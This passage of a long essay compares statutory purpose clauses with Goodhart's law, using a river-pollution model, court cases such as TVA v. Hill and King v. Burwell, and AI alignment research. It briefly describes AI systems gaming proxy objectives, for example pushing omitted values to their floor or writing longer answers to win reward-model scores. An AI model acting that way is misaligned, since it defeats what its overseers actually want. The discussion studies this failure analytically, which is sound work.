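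Their example is a system that recommends content and affects four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is hard to measure. It leaves out diversity, which is also hard to measure, and well-being, which is much harder. In their simulation, the designer gains at first, then the gains level off and turn into losses. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the objective includes. With all four attributes at 5, the designer's total is 20 and the system's score is 10. If no attribute can go below zero and the system maximizes its score, the two attributes in its objective rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. This raises the system's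 score to 14.1 and lowers the designer's total to the same number.

They first prove that if the optimisation settles on some final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise the robot could still lower one of them slightly and spend what it saved on an attribute that its objective mentions. As they point out, this need not be a bad outcome, since the floor might be tolerable. Their main theorem shows when it is bad. It assumes the following:

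- The objective is fixed, omits at least one attribute, and always rises when an attribute that it mentions rises.
- The person always prefers more of every attribute, and more of any attribute always uses up more of the limited resources.
- For any level of value to the person, the possible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
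- At least one unmentioned attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

Under these conditions, full optimisation leaves the person at or below any given level of value if the floor is set low enough for that level. Without the third condition this can fail, because some incomplete objectives would let the robot raise its score indefinitely while the person's position kept returning to an acceptable level.

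The river statute is a small case of this model, with clean water as the mentioned attribute and B's finances as the unmentioned one. The last condition matters most for statutes. If B can lose up to 360, an interpreter can push the joint gain down to −120. If another law capped the towns' compliance costs at 100, the interpreter could not go past *x* = 10, and the joint gain would never fall below 40, though B would still be worse off than it had agreed to be. Many losses under real statutes are limited in this way, because towns can go bankrupt and constitutions protect some interests, so "arbitrarily bad" is probably too strong for law. The first theorem applies more easily to law. It implies that whatever the purpose clause leaves out tends to end up as low as the rest of the legal system allows.

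Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also explain why pursuing a purpose a little can help. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value the person gets from it per unit of the limited resource. In the river example, the sensitivity of clean water is 6/*x* and that of B's money is 1. At *x* = 2, clean water gives three times as much value as money for the same resources, and at *x* = 6 the two are equal. They prove that if the objective consists of the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing, small improvements in the objective also make the person better off. A purpose clause that names whatever the enactors most lacked would satisfy the first part of that condition, at least at first.

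Adding the omitted interest to the clause might not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent has accurate data on both, but if it trades one against the other at the wrong rate, it may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

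The same can happen in the river example. Suppose the clause read "to reduce pollution and to support river towns", and the interpreter counted each unit of B's gain as worth *k* units of A's. He would choose *x* = 6/*k*. With *k* = 1 he picks 6, the joint maximum. With *k* = 0.9 he picks about 6.7, which B would have refused, and with *k* = 0.5 he picks 12. Undervaluing the towns by just over 5% is enough to make him choose an *x* that B would have refused. The margin is this small because B gains very little at the joint maximum, but the example shows how much can depend on the weights that a list of purposes leaves out.

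### Which of Goodhart's variants is this?

The extremal variant fits best. From *x* = 0 to *x* = 6, stringency and joint gain rise together, so anyone who had seen only cases in that range would conclude that more enforcement is better. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant in two. In one kind, "model insufficiency", someone relies on a simplified relationship that is roughly right in the familiar range but omits terms that matter more outside it. B's cost is such a term. It is easy to overlook at *x* = 1, where it is 1 and A's gain is 12, but at *x* = 12 both are 144.

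In a "change in regime", the relationship itself is different beyond some point. In the river example, this would happen if the town's only factory closed once *x* passed 9, costing B an extra 100. The joint gain would then drop from 72 at *x* = 8 to −40 at *x* = 10.

*Embedded Agency* compares the extremal variant to extrapolation, and warns that it often involves a sharp change, with little or no sign of trouble while optimisation is weak. That is true of the factory closure but only partly true of the original model. Starting from *x* = 0, the first three steps of two units add 20, 12 and 4 to the joint gain, and the fourth subtracts 4. Somebody who tracked B's costs could predict that the joint gain would start to fall, but an interpreter who looked only at pollution could not, since each step removes the same 10%.

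One might object that someone merely forgot to count a cost, and that calling this a Goodhart effect adds nothing. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes some failures of AI training in roughly this way. It treats the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part, so a system that maximizes the training reward gets less of the true reward than it could have. The river statute fits this formula, with 12*x* as the stated part and 40 − *x*² as the missing part.

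An omitted cost doesn't always make the joint gain rise and then fall. If B's cost were 5*x* instead of *x*², the joint gain would be 40 + 7*x*, which keeps rising with *x*. B would still have refused anything above *x* = 8, so the interpreter could exceed B's consent. If B's cost were 15*x*, the joint gain would be 40 − 3*x*, and pursuing the purpose would reduce it from the first unit. The omission explains why an interpreter might exceed B's consent, but pursuing the purpose helps at first and does harm later only if the cost starts small and grows faster than the benefit.

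The regressional variant fits poorly because the model contains no noise. It would apply if judges had to estimate how much pollution each reading would remove, since the reading with the highest estimate would tend to be one whose effect they had overestimated. Discounting high estimates would reduce that error, but it would not help B, because the pollution estimates in the model are already correct.

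The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law. If very tall basketball players are still better on average than shorter ones, height is still a useful measure. The objection is reasonable, and on that view the regressional variant would not explain a reversal.

Causal Goodhart would occur on the river if factories responded to strict inspections by pumping their waste into the groundwater, so that enforcement rose but pollution did not fall. The interpreter would then have failed even by the purpose clause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a parallel in AI, where informative answers tend to be long, so a system may learn to write longer answers that are no better. In the river model, by contrast, the link between enforcement and pollution holds all the way to *x* = 20. In a survey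 of many rivers whose enforcement levels already differed for unrelated reasons, the blocs along the strictest rivers would still be jointly worse off than with no law, although nobody had intervened to test the link.

The adversarial variant falls outside the basic model, in which a conscientious official does all the damage, but it could easily make matters worse. Suppose the first draft of the clause read "to reduce pollution at reasonable cost", and A's staff, who expect courts to rely on the clause, quietly have the last three words removed. If the courts then choose *x* = 10, A gets 120 instead of 72. Litigants can also exploit the clause. Factories on another river, which gain whenever B's factories face higher costs, could sue the agency for lax enforcement and cite the purpose clause every time. They would be trying to hurt competitors, but their arguments would look like any other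 argument for cleaner water. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call Campbell's law, where somebody who knows which measure the decision-maker will use arranges for high scores to serve his own goal as well.

These cases still work through the extremal effect, because the harm comes from the high value of *x*, whoever pushed it there. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversary may act by creating extremal effects. Manheim goes further in a comment on *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, arguing that failures involving several agents are always single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

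B may also expect the courts to choose *x* = 10, in which case it would demand a subsidy of at least 100 before voting yes. If A could not find the money, there would be no statute. Manning made this point about judges who override details, and it applies here even if no judge ever does so, as long as B fears that one will.

### When harder pursuit does no harm

In the simplest case, the interpreter has few choices. If the operative text allowed nothing above *x* = 6, he could pursue the purpose as hard as he liked and still reach the joint maximum. If the dispute were between readings that amount to *x* = 3 and *x* = 5, pursuing the purpose would lead him to 5, the jointly better of the two, although this would breach the deal in which B held out for 4.

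The range of choices can matter more than the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify proxies by what happens to the goal when we look only at higher and higher values of the proxy. On the river, with a ceiling of 6, stringency stays informative about the joint gain, which reaches its maximum, so there is no Goodhart effect. With a ceiling of 9, the joint gain ends at 67, below its maximum of 76, which they would call a weak Goodhart effect. With a ceiling of 20, it ends at the lowest value in the whole range, which they would call a strong one. They also describe a "benign" case, in which the proxy becomes less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. So evidence that a purpose clause has become a less precise guide in hard cases would not show that following it does harm.

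Limited effort can have the same effect as a ceiling. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that maximises λ times its proxy score minus a penalty for straying from its default behaviour, so a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. They prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law": under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about what people want can improve on the default for some positive λ. In the river example, an agency that started from *x* = 2 would increase the joint gain until *x* reached 6, and the gain would not fall below its starting value of 60 until *x* passed 10.

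The result doesn't identify the right amount of pressure. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. The river statute's purpose clause has the same weakness. It would read the same if B's cost were 2*x*², which would put the peak at 3, or half of *x*², which would put it at 12. A statute's interpreter is somewhat better off, though, because the operative provisions give clues. A subsidy of 40 suggests the towns expected costs of no more than about 40.

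Marklund and colleagues also prove that strong pursuit of a fixed objective ends in catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information. But the basic version of this result assumes that you can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another. An extension groups similar outcomes into clusters and lets the agent generalise within a cluster but not between clusters. Neither assumption fits the river example, where anyone who knew B's costs at *x* = 4 and *x* = 6 could roughly estimate its costs at 8.

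A purpose clause can also include its own limit. If the clause read "to reduce pollution by 30%", an interpreter would satisfy it at *x* = 6 and have no reason to go further. "To reduce pollution at a cost that river towns can bear" would also help, though somebody would still have to decide what the towns can bear. But the limit has to match the deal. A target of 50% would take the interpreter to *x* = 10, and he could cite the statute's words to justify it.

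There is also no reversal if the enactors all wanted more. Suppose the towns drew their drinking water from the river, so that B's benefit from each further reduction exceeded its cost all the way to *x* = 20. Suppose too that the blocs had settled for weak enforcement only because the agency had few inspectors. If the agency later hired more, strict enforcement would bring the blocs closer to what they had hoped for. The same holds if nobody bears the cost that the interpreter overlooks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, and its objective gives the mentioned ones the same value as the person does, any improvement in the objective is an improvement for the person. On the river, this would require A or the taxpayers to pay all of B's extra costs as enforcement rose.

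They also find that people can avoid harm by revising the objective often enough, provided that the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than they can react. Legislatures can amend statutes, but B would need to get a new bill past the same veto points, and A, which now benefits from strict enforcement, could block it.

Finally, costs can change after the blocs make their deal. Suppose they agreed on *x* = 6, and a new filter later cut the towns' costs to a quarter of *x*². Enforcement at *x* = 12 would then cost B 36, the same as *x* = 6 cost when B voted. An agency that moved to 12 would double the amount of pollution it removed, which would break the deal if B had agreed to a level of enforcement but not if B had agreed to a burden.

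## What have courts done when a purpose was pressed hard?

Courts apply very different amounts of optimisation pressure to a statute's purpose. A court can use the purpose as a filter and reject any reading that would defeat it. It can use the purpose as a tie-breaker when the other evidence about the text supports two readings equally. Or it can maximise the purpose by choosing whichever available reading advances it most.

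Suppose the lawyers in a case about the river statute offer five readings of "appropriate" limits, with stringencies of 0, 4, 6, 12 and 20. A judge who uses the statute's purpose as a filter rejects only 0, because a law that never cleans the river defeats its purpose. A judge who uses it as a tie-breaker consults it only after other evidence has narrowed the choice, and if 4 and 6 remain, selects 6. A judge who maximises the purpose selects 20, which leaves the two blocs jointly far worse off than they would be with no law.

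A judge who uses a purpose to rule out readings can gradually end up maximizing it, much as the regulator in Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model applies more pressure by raising its threshold. The threshold is low if the judge rejects only readings that "negate" the purpose, and higher if the judge rejects any reading that somewhat frustrates it. If every shortfall counts as frustration, only the reading that best serves the purpose survives.

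If the lawyers offer only two readings, 0 and 12, a judge who uses the purpose as a filter and a judge who maximizes it will both choose 12, so we can't tell from the result which method a judge used.

### Purpose as a filter

Stack finds the filter in Supreme Court decisions from the early twentieth century on, and gives most attention to *King v. Burwell*. The health insurance law in that case required insurers to accept sick customers at the same price as healthy ones, required most people to buy insurance, and gave people of limited means tax credits to help pay for it. Congress stated in the law's findings that without the purchase requirement, many people would wait to buy insurance until they needed care. Premiums would then rise, healthy people would drop out, and premiums would rise again, in what economists call a death spiral.

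The challengers' literal reading of "established by the State" would have denied the credits to buyers in the thirty-four states that had not set up exchanges. The Court first found the words ambiguous in context. Under the challengers' reading, for example, federal exchanges would have had no "qualified individuals" to serve, although other provisions were written as if every exchange would have some. The Court then used the law's purpose to resolve the ambiguity, rejecting the literal reading because it would probably cause the death spirals that Congress had designed the law to avoid.

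The Court also went no further than it needed to. At the time, the law gave credits only to households with incomes between one and four times the federal poverty line. Giving credits to richer households would have come closer to the "near-universal coverage" in the findings, but nothing in the Court's reasoning supported doing so. The findings are not strictly a purpose clause, but Stack counts them because they amount to declarations of policy.

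*Johnson v. Robison* (1974) concerned an act that paid for veterans' education. Its stated purposes included making military service more attractive, helping people whose service had interrupted their careers, and extending higher education to deserving young people who might not otherwise afford it. Robison, a conscientious objector who had done civilian instead of military service, relied on the last purpose. Taken alone, it would have covered him, but also a poor student who had done neither. The Court read the purposes together and concluded that the act mainly aimed to help people readjust after active duty.

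Stack presents the decision as rejecting a reading that would have thwarted the act's purposes. It is a weaker example than *King* because the act's eligibility rules already excluded Robison, and he argued that the exclusion was unconstitutional. Still, it shows how a list of purposes can restrain someone who wants to pursue only one of them.

Using a statute's purpose as a filter threatens a legislative bargain more when it narrows an exemption. In *Roland Electrical v. Walling* (1946), an electrical company that served other businesses claimed the exemption for any "retail or service establishment" in the federal law on wages and hours. The Court accepted that those words could be read to cover the company. But the law's declared purpose was to eliminate labour conditions that kept workers below a minimum standard of living, and the Court feared that firms paying low wages would undercut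 those that complied. It limited the exemption to businesses comparable to a local merchant who serves final consumers. The Court left such merchants exempt, even though abolishing the exemption would have served the declared purpose better.

ERISA, the pensions and benefits law, did not specify how closely courts should review an employer's refusal to pay a benefit. In *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), Firestone wanted judges to defer to the employer. The Court refused, partly because ERISA declares a policy of protecting employees, and deference would have protected them less than the law had before ERISA. Firestone objected that strict review would discourage employers from creating plans at all. Like the towns' bills in the river model, this was a harm that the stated purpose left out. The Court considered it but thought the benefits outweighed it. The Court also let employers limit the effect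 of its ruling, because courts defer if a plan expressly gives its administrator discretion.

Sometimes the stated purpose contains a limit. The Clean Water Act aims to restore the nation's waters, but it also declares a policy of preserving the states' primary responsibility for preventing pollution. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), four justices led by Scalia relied on that policy to support a narrow reading of "waters". In *Merrill Lynch v. Dabit* (2006), the Court instead relied on a stated purpose to support a broad reading. Congress had restricted securities class actions in federal court in 1995, and plaintiffs had responded by suing in state court. In 1998, Congress passed a second law to stop "certain" state lawsuits from frustrating the first. The Court read the second law's bar on state class actions broadly because a narrow reading would have let plaintiffs keep avoiding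 the first law.

Stack collected these cases to show that the practice exists, and they do, but they don't show how common it is. He writes that the Court has relied on enacted purposes scores of times, but he did not sample disputes over statutes with purpose clauses and count how often the clause mattered. He also acknowledges that purposes were not always decisive and usually appeared beside other arguments. The decisions below, in which courts refused to press a purpose, are also selected examples.

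In some of the cases he cites, justices also disagreed about whether the majority had followed a stated purpose. In *Adoptive Couple v. Baby Girl* (2013), Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of openly disliking the purpose of the Indian Child Welfare Act. Congress had passed the Act because an "alarmingly high percentage" of Indian families were losing their children. The majority worried that her reading would make it harder to find adoptive homes for those children.

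### Purpose as a tie-breaker

Scalia and Garner would use a statute's purpose only to choose among readings that its words already permit. Kovner reports that Scalia also required the interpreter to define the purpose precisely, and not in a way that "smuggles in the answer" to the question in the case.

The Court took a similar view of an introductory clause in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), a case about the right to bear arms. The Second Amendment begins by mentioning the need for a well-regulated militia, and the District argued that this clause confined the right to people serving in one. Scalia, writing for the majority, held that an introductory clause can resolve an ambiguity in the operative words but can't expand or limit them. Stack replies that the Court's authorities concerned old statutory preambles, and that their reasoning doesn't apply to enacted purposes.

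*Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) shows why Scalia cared about how an interpreter describes a purpose. The First Step Act of 2018 allowed more drug offenders to receive sentences below the usual mandatory minimum. An offender qualifies if he "does not have" three listed kinds of criminal record, joined by "and". The Court had to decide whether any one of the three disqualifies him or only all three together. The majority held that one is enough, partly for the textual reason that the more lenient reading would make the first item on the list redundant. It also argued that its reading separated serious offenders from less serious ones, whereas the lenient reading could help a person with a worse record and exclude someone with a better one.

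Justice Neil Gorsuch relied mainly on the text in his dissent, but he opened by describing the act as an effort to reduce the prison population and noted that the majority's reading would help far fewer people. Kovner observes that each side accused the other of relying on purpose. The majority's reading fits better if the purpose is to sort offenders by seriousness, and the dissent's fits better if the purpose is leniency.

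Leniency also has no obvious stopping point, whereas a statute can fully achieve the aim of sorting offenders correctly. A law that excused every offender would be more lenient still. So part of the dispute in *Pulsifer* was whether the purpose was a quantity to increase or a task to complete, which a tie-breaking rule can't resolve. But each side had inferred the purpose it argued for, and a well-drafted purpose clause might have settled the question.

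### Australia's instruction to "best achieve" a purpose

Some purposivists have asked courts to use purpose as more than a filter or a tie-breaker. Hart and Sacks, according to Stack, urged judges to carry a purpose forward as far as the text permits. Australia has enacted a rule close to this for how courts read federal legislation, in section 15AA of its Acts Interpretation Act 1901, and Parliament strengthened the wording in 2011.

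Under the older wording, a court had to prefer a reading that "would promote" the purpose or object of an act to one that would not. This sorts readings into two groups without ranking them within each group. In the river example, stringencies of 4, 6, 12 and 20 all promote the purpose of reducing pollution, so a court would have to reject 0 but would choose among the rest on other grounds. Under the amended wording, a court must prefer the interpretation that "would best achieve" the purpose to every other interpretation. If the purpose is simply "to reduce pollution", 20 achieves it best. The section applies whether or not the act expressly states its purpose.

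Under the amended section, a judge still compares interpretations, so the judge can't use it to adopt a meaning that the words don't allow. Its effect also depends on how the court describes the purpose. If the purpose is to reduce pollution as far as river towns can afford, the reading that best achieves it may be 6, or even 4.

The classic warning against reading such a rule too strongly comes from the High Court of Australia's decision in *Carr v The State of Western Australia* (2007). Police secretly filmed Michael Carr making admissions in a police station lockup. Western Australian law barred evidence of a suspect's admission to a serious offence unless the prosecution had it on videotape, or could show a reasonable excuse or exceptional circumstances. One part of the law assumed that a suspect would consent to filming, so Carr argued that the law excluded recordings made without consent.

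Chief Justice Murray Gleeson rejected this argument. He accepted that the state's own version of section 15AA, in the older "promote" form, applied. But he thought it might help little where a provision balances competing interests and the doubt is about how far it goes. He wrote that the general purpose of the videotaping law was reasonably clear and that the law reflected a political compromise, so the question was "how far does the legislation go in pursuit of that purpose". A court that assumed the answer was "as far as possible" might contradict the legislature's evident intention and do the legislature's job.

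He gave the example of an income tax act, which one could say exists to raise revenue. Nobody thinks courts must therefore read every provision in the way that raises the most. Sometimes the text or background materials reveal a more specific purpose that helps, and where they don't, the text controls.

In *Carr*, the legislature had pursued its general aim through a particular rule of exclusion with two exceptions. The prosecution had a videotape, so the rule did not apply. Suspects still had some protection, because a judge could exclude an admission as unfair under the common law. Carr had tried a version of the unfairness argument in the court below and lost.

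Gleeson wrote before the 2011 amendment introduced "best achieve", but his reasoning didn't depend on the older word "promote". If the legislature aimed at a balance, the reading that best achieves its purpose is the one that best achieves that balance, and the court still has to work out where the balance lies. The amendment arguably weakens his warning in one respect. Under the older wording, a judge could say that both sides' readings promoted the purpose and then turn to other evidence, which is harder now because one reading will usually achieve the purpose better than the other.

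Recent remarks by High Court judges could support either overriding a law's limits to serve its purpose or respecting those limits. In *Ravbar v Commonwealth* (2025), the court upheld a law that put a construction union under outside administration. According to a commentary from the Australian Taxation Office, Justice Michelle Gordon distinguished a law's purpose from the means of achieving it. If limits count only as means, they fall outside the purpose that section 15AA tells courts to achieve, and a judge could more easily override them. But Justice James Edelman insisted that a court may never add to a purpose or subtract from it, and Justice Jayne Jagot noted that a law can have several purposes, at different levels of generality. An interpreter who accepted both remarks would find it harder to reduce the purpose of a tax act to "raise revenue". The judges were deciding whether the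 law was constitutional, so they did not have to say how strongly section 15AA favours purpose over other considerations.

In *Mellouli v. Lynch* (2015), the US Supreme Court looked for a stopping point without any such section. The case concerned a law that lets the government deport a non-citizen convicted under a state law "relating to" a federally controlled drug. Kansas controlled 306 drugs, and all but nine were on the federal list. The government argued that a conviction under the Kansas law was therefore enough. The Court disagreed, partly because that argument would allow deportation whenever the two lists overlapped at all, and perhaps even for a gun offence connected with drugs. Kovner, who argued the case for the government, thinks the text did not settle the question and that the Court inferred how far Congress would have wanted to go.

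### American refusals to press a purpose further

American courts most often quote a statement on this subject from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987). Police arrested Gloria Rodriguez for selling cocaine, and while she was on release they arrested her again for selling heroin. A 1984 law required an extra sentence of at least two years for anyone who committed a felony on release. The trial judge imposed that sentence but suspended it and put her on probation, using a power federal judges had long held under a different statute.

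The appeals court held that the 1984 law had taken away judges' power to suspend the extra sentence. It relied partly on its understanding of the law's broad purposes, which included reducing crime by people on release and reducing judges' discretion over sentences. Removing the power would serve both. The Supreme Court reversed. It wrote that no legislation "pursues its purposes at all costs", and that choosing which competing values to sacrifice for an objective is "the very essence of legislative choice". It concluded that assuming whatever furthers a law's main objective must be the law would frustrate what the legislature intended.

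In this passage, the court states the case against maximising about as clearly as any court has, but the decision hardly depended on it. The two statutes were compatible, since one set a minimum sentence and the other allowed a judge to suspend it. Courts don't readily infer that a new law has silently repealed an old one. Elsewhere in the same 1984 law, Congress had expressly removed the power to suspend certain sentences, so it knew how to remove that power when it wanted to. The court discussed purpose last, introducing its remarks with the word "additionally".

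The purposes in *Rodriguez* were also ones the appeals court had attributed to the law, and the opinion cites no purpose clause. The same reasoning should apply to a stated purpose, because the objection is to assuming that serving a purpose more is always better. But a court that disregards a purpose Congress enacted has more to explain than one that disregards a purpose another court inferred.

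*Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025) comes closer to that situation because it concerned the ADA. Karyn Stanley, a firefighter who retired because of Parkinson's disease, sued over a policy that gave people who retired with disabilities a shorter health insurance subsidy than people who retired after twenty-five years of service. The ADA's employment rules protect a "qualified individual", someone who can do the essential work of a job that she "holds or desires". The majority concluded that a retiree who neither holds nor wants a job does not qualify. Covering retirees would have advanced the act's stated aim of eliminating discrimination, but the majority did not accept this as a reason to stretch the definition. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson criticised the majority for reading the words with too little regard for what Congress was trying to achieve.

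In the bankruptcy case *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012), the owners of a hotel wanted to sell it without letting the bank that had lent against it use the debt as a bid. They proposed to protect the bank in another way, under a more general provision. The Court held that the general aim of protecting secured lenders could not displace the specific method Congress had chosen for such sales. Stack thinks this misuses the rule that specific provisions prevail over general ones, because the rule applies when two operative provisions conflict, and a purpose is not an operative provision. He is right that an unrestricted version of the rule would leave enacted purposes with no effect, since almost every provision is more specific than a purpose. But the opinion can also be read more narrowly, as rejecting an attempt to replace a chosen means with a supposedly equivalent one.

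### Agencies with a duty to pursue a purpose

Officials apply a statute every day, but courts consider it only when someone sues, and they review only a small share of the officials' decisions. In *Purposivism in the Executive Branch*, Stack (2015) argues that these officials have a duty to pursue statutory purposes. He describes that duty in terms much closer to maximizing a purpose than to using it as a filter, which is what he recommends for courts.

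He derives the duty from the way Congress sets up agencies. A regulatory statute grants an agency powers, obliges it to use them and provides purposes or principles to guide it. The Constitution requires at least an "intelligible principle", although the Supreme Court has accepted very vague ones. The agency must work out the statute's purposes and compare the available actions against them. It should then choose the one that, other things equal, "best carries them forward", while adopting only interpretations that the text permits. The law therefore guides an agency's choices even among actions it does not prohibit.

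This duty has the same basic form as Australia's "best achieve" rule, except that the agency may use only the means the statute permits, and other things must be equal. Stack concedes that they rarely are, because purposes conflict and statutes restrict the available means. If "other things" includes the costs that opponents bargained to avoid, an agency can follow his advice without ruining the river towns. Otherwise, the text is the only limit on how far the agency must pursue the purpose.

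Agencies may be better placed than courts to know what bargain legislators struck. In a survey of federal rule drafters that Stack cites, 78% said their agencies always or often took part in the technical drafting of statutes, and 59% said the same of policy drafting. Officials who took part may remember which group demanded which exemption. But agencies also have reasons to press a statute's purpose further. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's norms for agencies, but not for courts, include giving "energy and breadth" to all the programmes in their charge.

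In one of Stack's examples, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission in 2010 to write rules to prevent television advertisements from being louder than the programmes around them. Some companies wanted the rules to cover only the advertisements they inserted themselves, not those that cable networks had embedded in their programming. The commission covered both, which served the purpose fully. But the purpose had a limit, because once an advertisement is no louder than its programme, turning it down further achieves nothing that Congress asked for.

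The limit is less obvious in the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), industry groups argued that the agency should consider the cost of compliance. The Supreme Court held that it could not do so when setting the standards, because the provision is about health and does not mention cost. An agency that pursues health without considering cost seems to resemble the interpreter in the river model, but here the operative text still set a limit, though a rather uncertain one, because the Court read "requisite" to mean no stricter than necessary.

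In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), an agency relied on a statute's purpose and the Supreme Court sided with it. The Endangered Species Act forbids anyone to "take" a protected animal, and defines taking to include harm. The Interior Department extended "harm" to serious habitat damage that actually kills or injures wildlife, and landowners and logging companies objected. The Court upheld the rule, citing the act's stated purpose of conserving the ecosystems on which endangered species depend. It held only that the statute permitted the department's reading. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, although Congress can still expressly leave choices to an agency.

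The Federal Reserve Board lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FRS v. Dimension Financial Corp* (1986). The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 gave the Board authority over companies that owned banks. It defined a bank as an institution that both accepts deposits that customers have "a legal right to withdraw on demand" and makes commercial loans. By the early 1980s some companies were setting up "nonbank banks" that met only half of the definition, or arguably neither half. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Ruling Gives Major Boost to ‘Non-Bank’ Banking* reported that Dimension planned 31 of them in 25 states. They would offer checking accounts and consumer loans but no commercial loans.

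The Board responded with broader definitions. It treated an account as a demand deposit if the bank paid on demand in practice, even if the bank could legally require notice. It also expanded "commercial loan" to include various money market transactions. It argued that the act's "plain purpose" was to regulate institutions that worked like banks, and it cited its power to issue rules to carry out the act's purposes and prevent evasion. Unusually, the Justice and Treasury departments opposed the Board, arguing that its rules contradicted Congress's intent.

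The Court struck down both definitions. A customer whose bank may require notice has no legal right to withdraw on demand, whatever the bank usually does. According to a later filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, the Court looked for the act's purpose first in its plain language and held that any shortfall in the law's protection was "a problem for Congress". The Board could carry out the act's purposes only within the limits set by the act's own definition. The Court also made the textualists' argument that an appeal to broad purpose ignores the "hard-fought compromises" that the final wording may reflect.

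Here, too, the operative text mostly decided the case. The definition was precise, and the Board's reading contradicted it. The Board had inferred the purpose, so the case doesn't show how the Court would have treated an enacted statement that the act should reach every institution that works like a bank. In 1987 Congress widened the definition to cover most federally insured banks, but it exempted several kinds of institution and let existing nonbank banks continue under restrictions. A court could not have produced those terms simply by following the purpose.

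### The dam and the snail darter

*TVA v. Hill* (1978) is the best-known American case in which a court seemed to follow a purpose regardless of cost. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 a biologist found the snail darter there, a small fish not known to live anywhere else. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act about four months later. The Interior Department then listed the fish as endangered and designated part of the river as its critical habitat, which the reservoir would destroy. Opponents of the dam sued to stop it. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the dam was almost finished and had cost more than $100 million.

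The act's stated purposes include providing a means to conserve the ecosystems on which endangered species depend. The act also declares a policy that all federal departments "shall seek to conserve endangered species", as Stack quotes it. The Authority asked the Court to recognise an exception for a project that was well under way when the act became law. It pointed out that Congress had kept funding the dam after learning about the fish, and that committees had said they wanted the dam finished.

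Six justices refused and stopped the dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had intended to halt and reverse the trend toward extinction "whatever the cost". Out of context, that phrase describes a goal to be maximized, and it directly conflicts with what the Court wrote nine years later in *Rodriguez*. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought the result absurd and would have read the act to apply only to projects at an earlier stage.

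But the outcome depended much more on section 7, an operative provision, than on the purposes. The section, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, first requires agencies to use their powers "in furtherance of the purposes" of the act, so Congress did write the purposes into a command. It also requires agencies to ensure that what they authorise, fund or carry out does not jeopardise the continued existence of an endangered species, or destroy or modify its critical habitat. Finishing the dam would have done both. Burger thought it would be hard to find a provision with plainer words. He also noted that earlier endangered species laws had required agencies to protect species only so far as was "practicable", and that Congress had left such language out of section 7.

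Changing the facts shows how much the operative text mattered. Suppose the dam had been certain to kill a tenth of the snail darters but had not threatened the species' survival or touched any critical habitat. Stopping it would still have served the purpose of conservation, but Section 7's ban on jeopardising a species would not have applied, and a court would have had much less reason to intervene. As Stack says, the purposes supported the Court's refusal to invent an exception, but the prohibition itself contained no exception for cost.

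*Hill* and *Rodriguez* are also more alike than their language suggests. In *Hill*, the Authority's argument about funding amounted to a claim that later spending laws had partly repealed section 7 without saying so. The U.S. Supreme Court disfavours implied repeals, so it rejected the argument, and it later cited *Hill* for the same rule in *Rodriguez*. The rule protected a sweeping prohibition in *Hill* and a judge's power to show leniency in *Rodriguez*, and neither result depended on how far the Court wanted to advance a statute's purpose.

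Congress responded in November 1978 by amending the act to create a committee of seven, mostly senior federal officials, which could exempt a project from section 7 if at least five members agreed. To grant an exemption, the committee had to find, among other things, that there was no reasonable alternative and that the project's benefits clearly outweighed those of protecting the species. Congress also told it to consider the Tellico Dam promptly. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused the dam an exemption, concluding that the benefits of completing it would not justify even the cost of the remaining work.

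The dam's supporters then bypassed the committee by adding a clause to a spending bill that exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act and any other law that would block it. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September 1979, and the Authority closed the gates that November. The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some to another river and later found others elsewhere. The government took it off the endangered species list in 2022.

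The omission of "practicable" is better evidence of what the enactors had agreed to in 1973 than the votes of 1978 and 1979, and it favours the Court's reading. The 1978 amendment did add a way to weigh costs, which section 7 had lacked, and this could suggest that the Court had reached an outcome Congress never accepted. But the members who voted in 1978 and 1979 were not all the same as those who had passed the act, and they knew about a conflict that few people had foreseen. Most of them also voted to keep the general prohibition and make exemptions hard to get.

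## What do experiments on reward-model overoptimization show?

AI researchers can experiment on reward models, the scoring models that developers use to train chatbots. They can increase the optimisation pressure on a score in small steps and check at each step whether the answers are still improving. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on *TVA v. Hill* by repeating the case with a slightly weaker commitment to conservation.

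### Training a reward model and optimising against it

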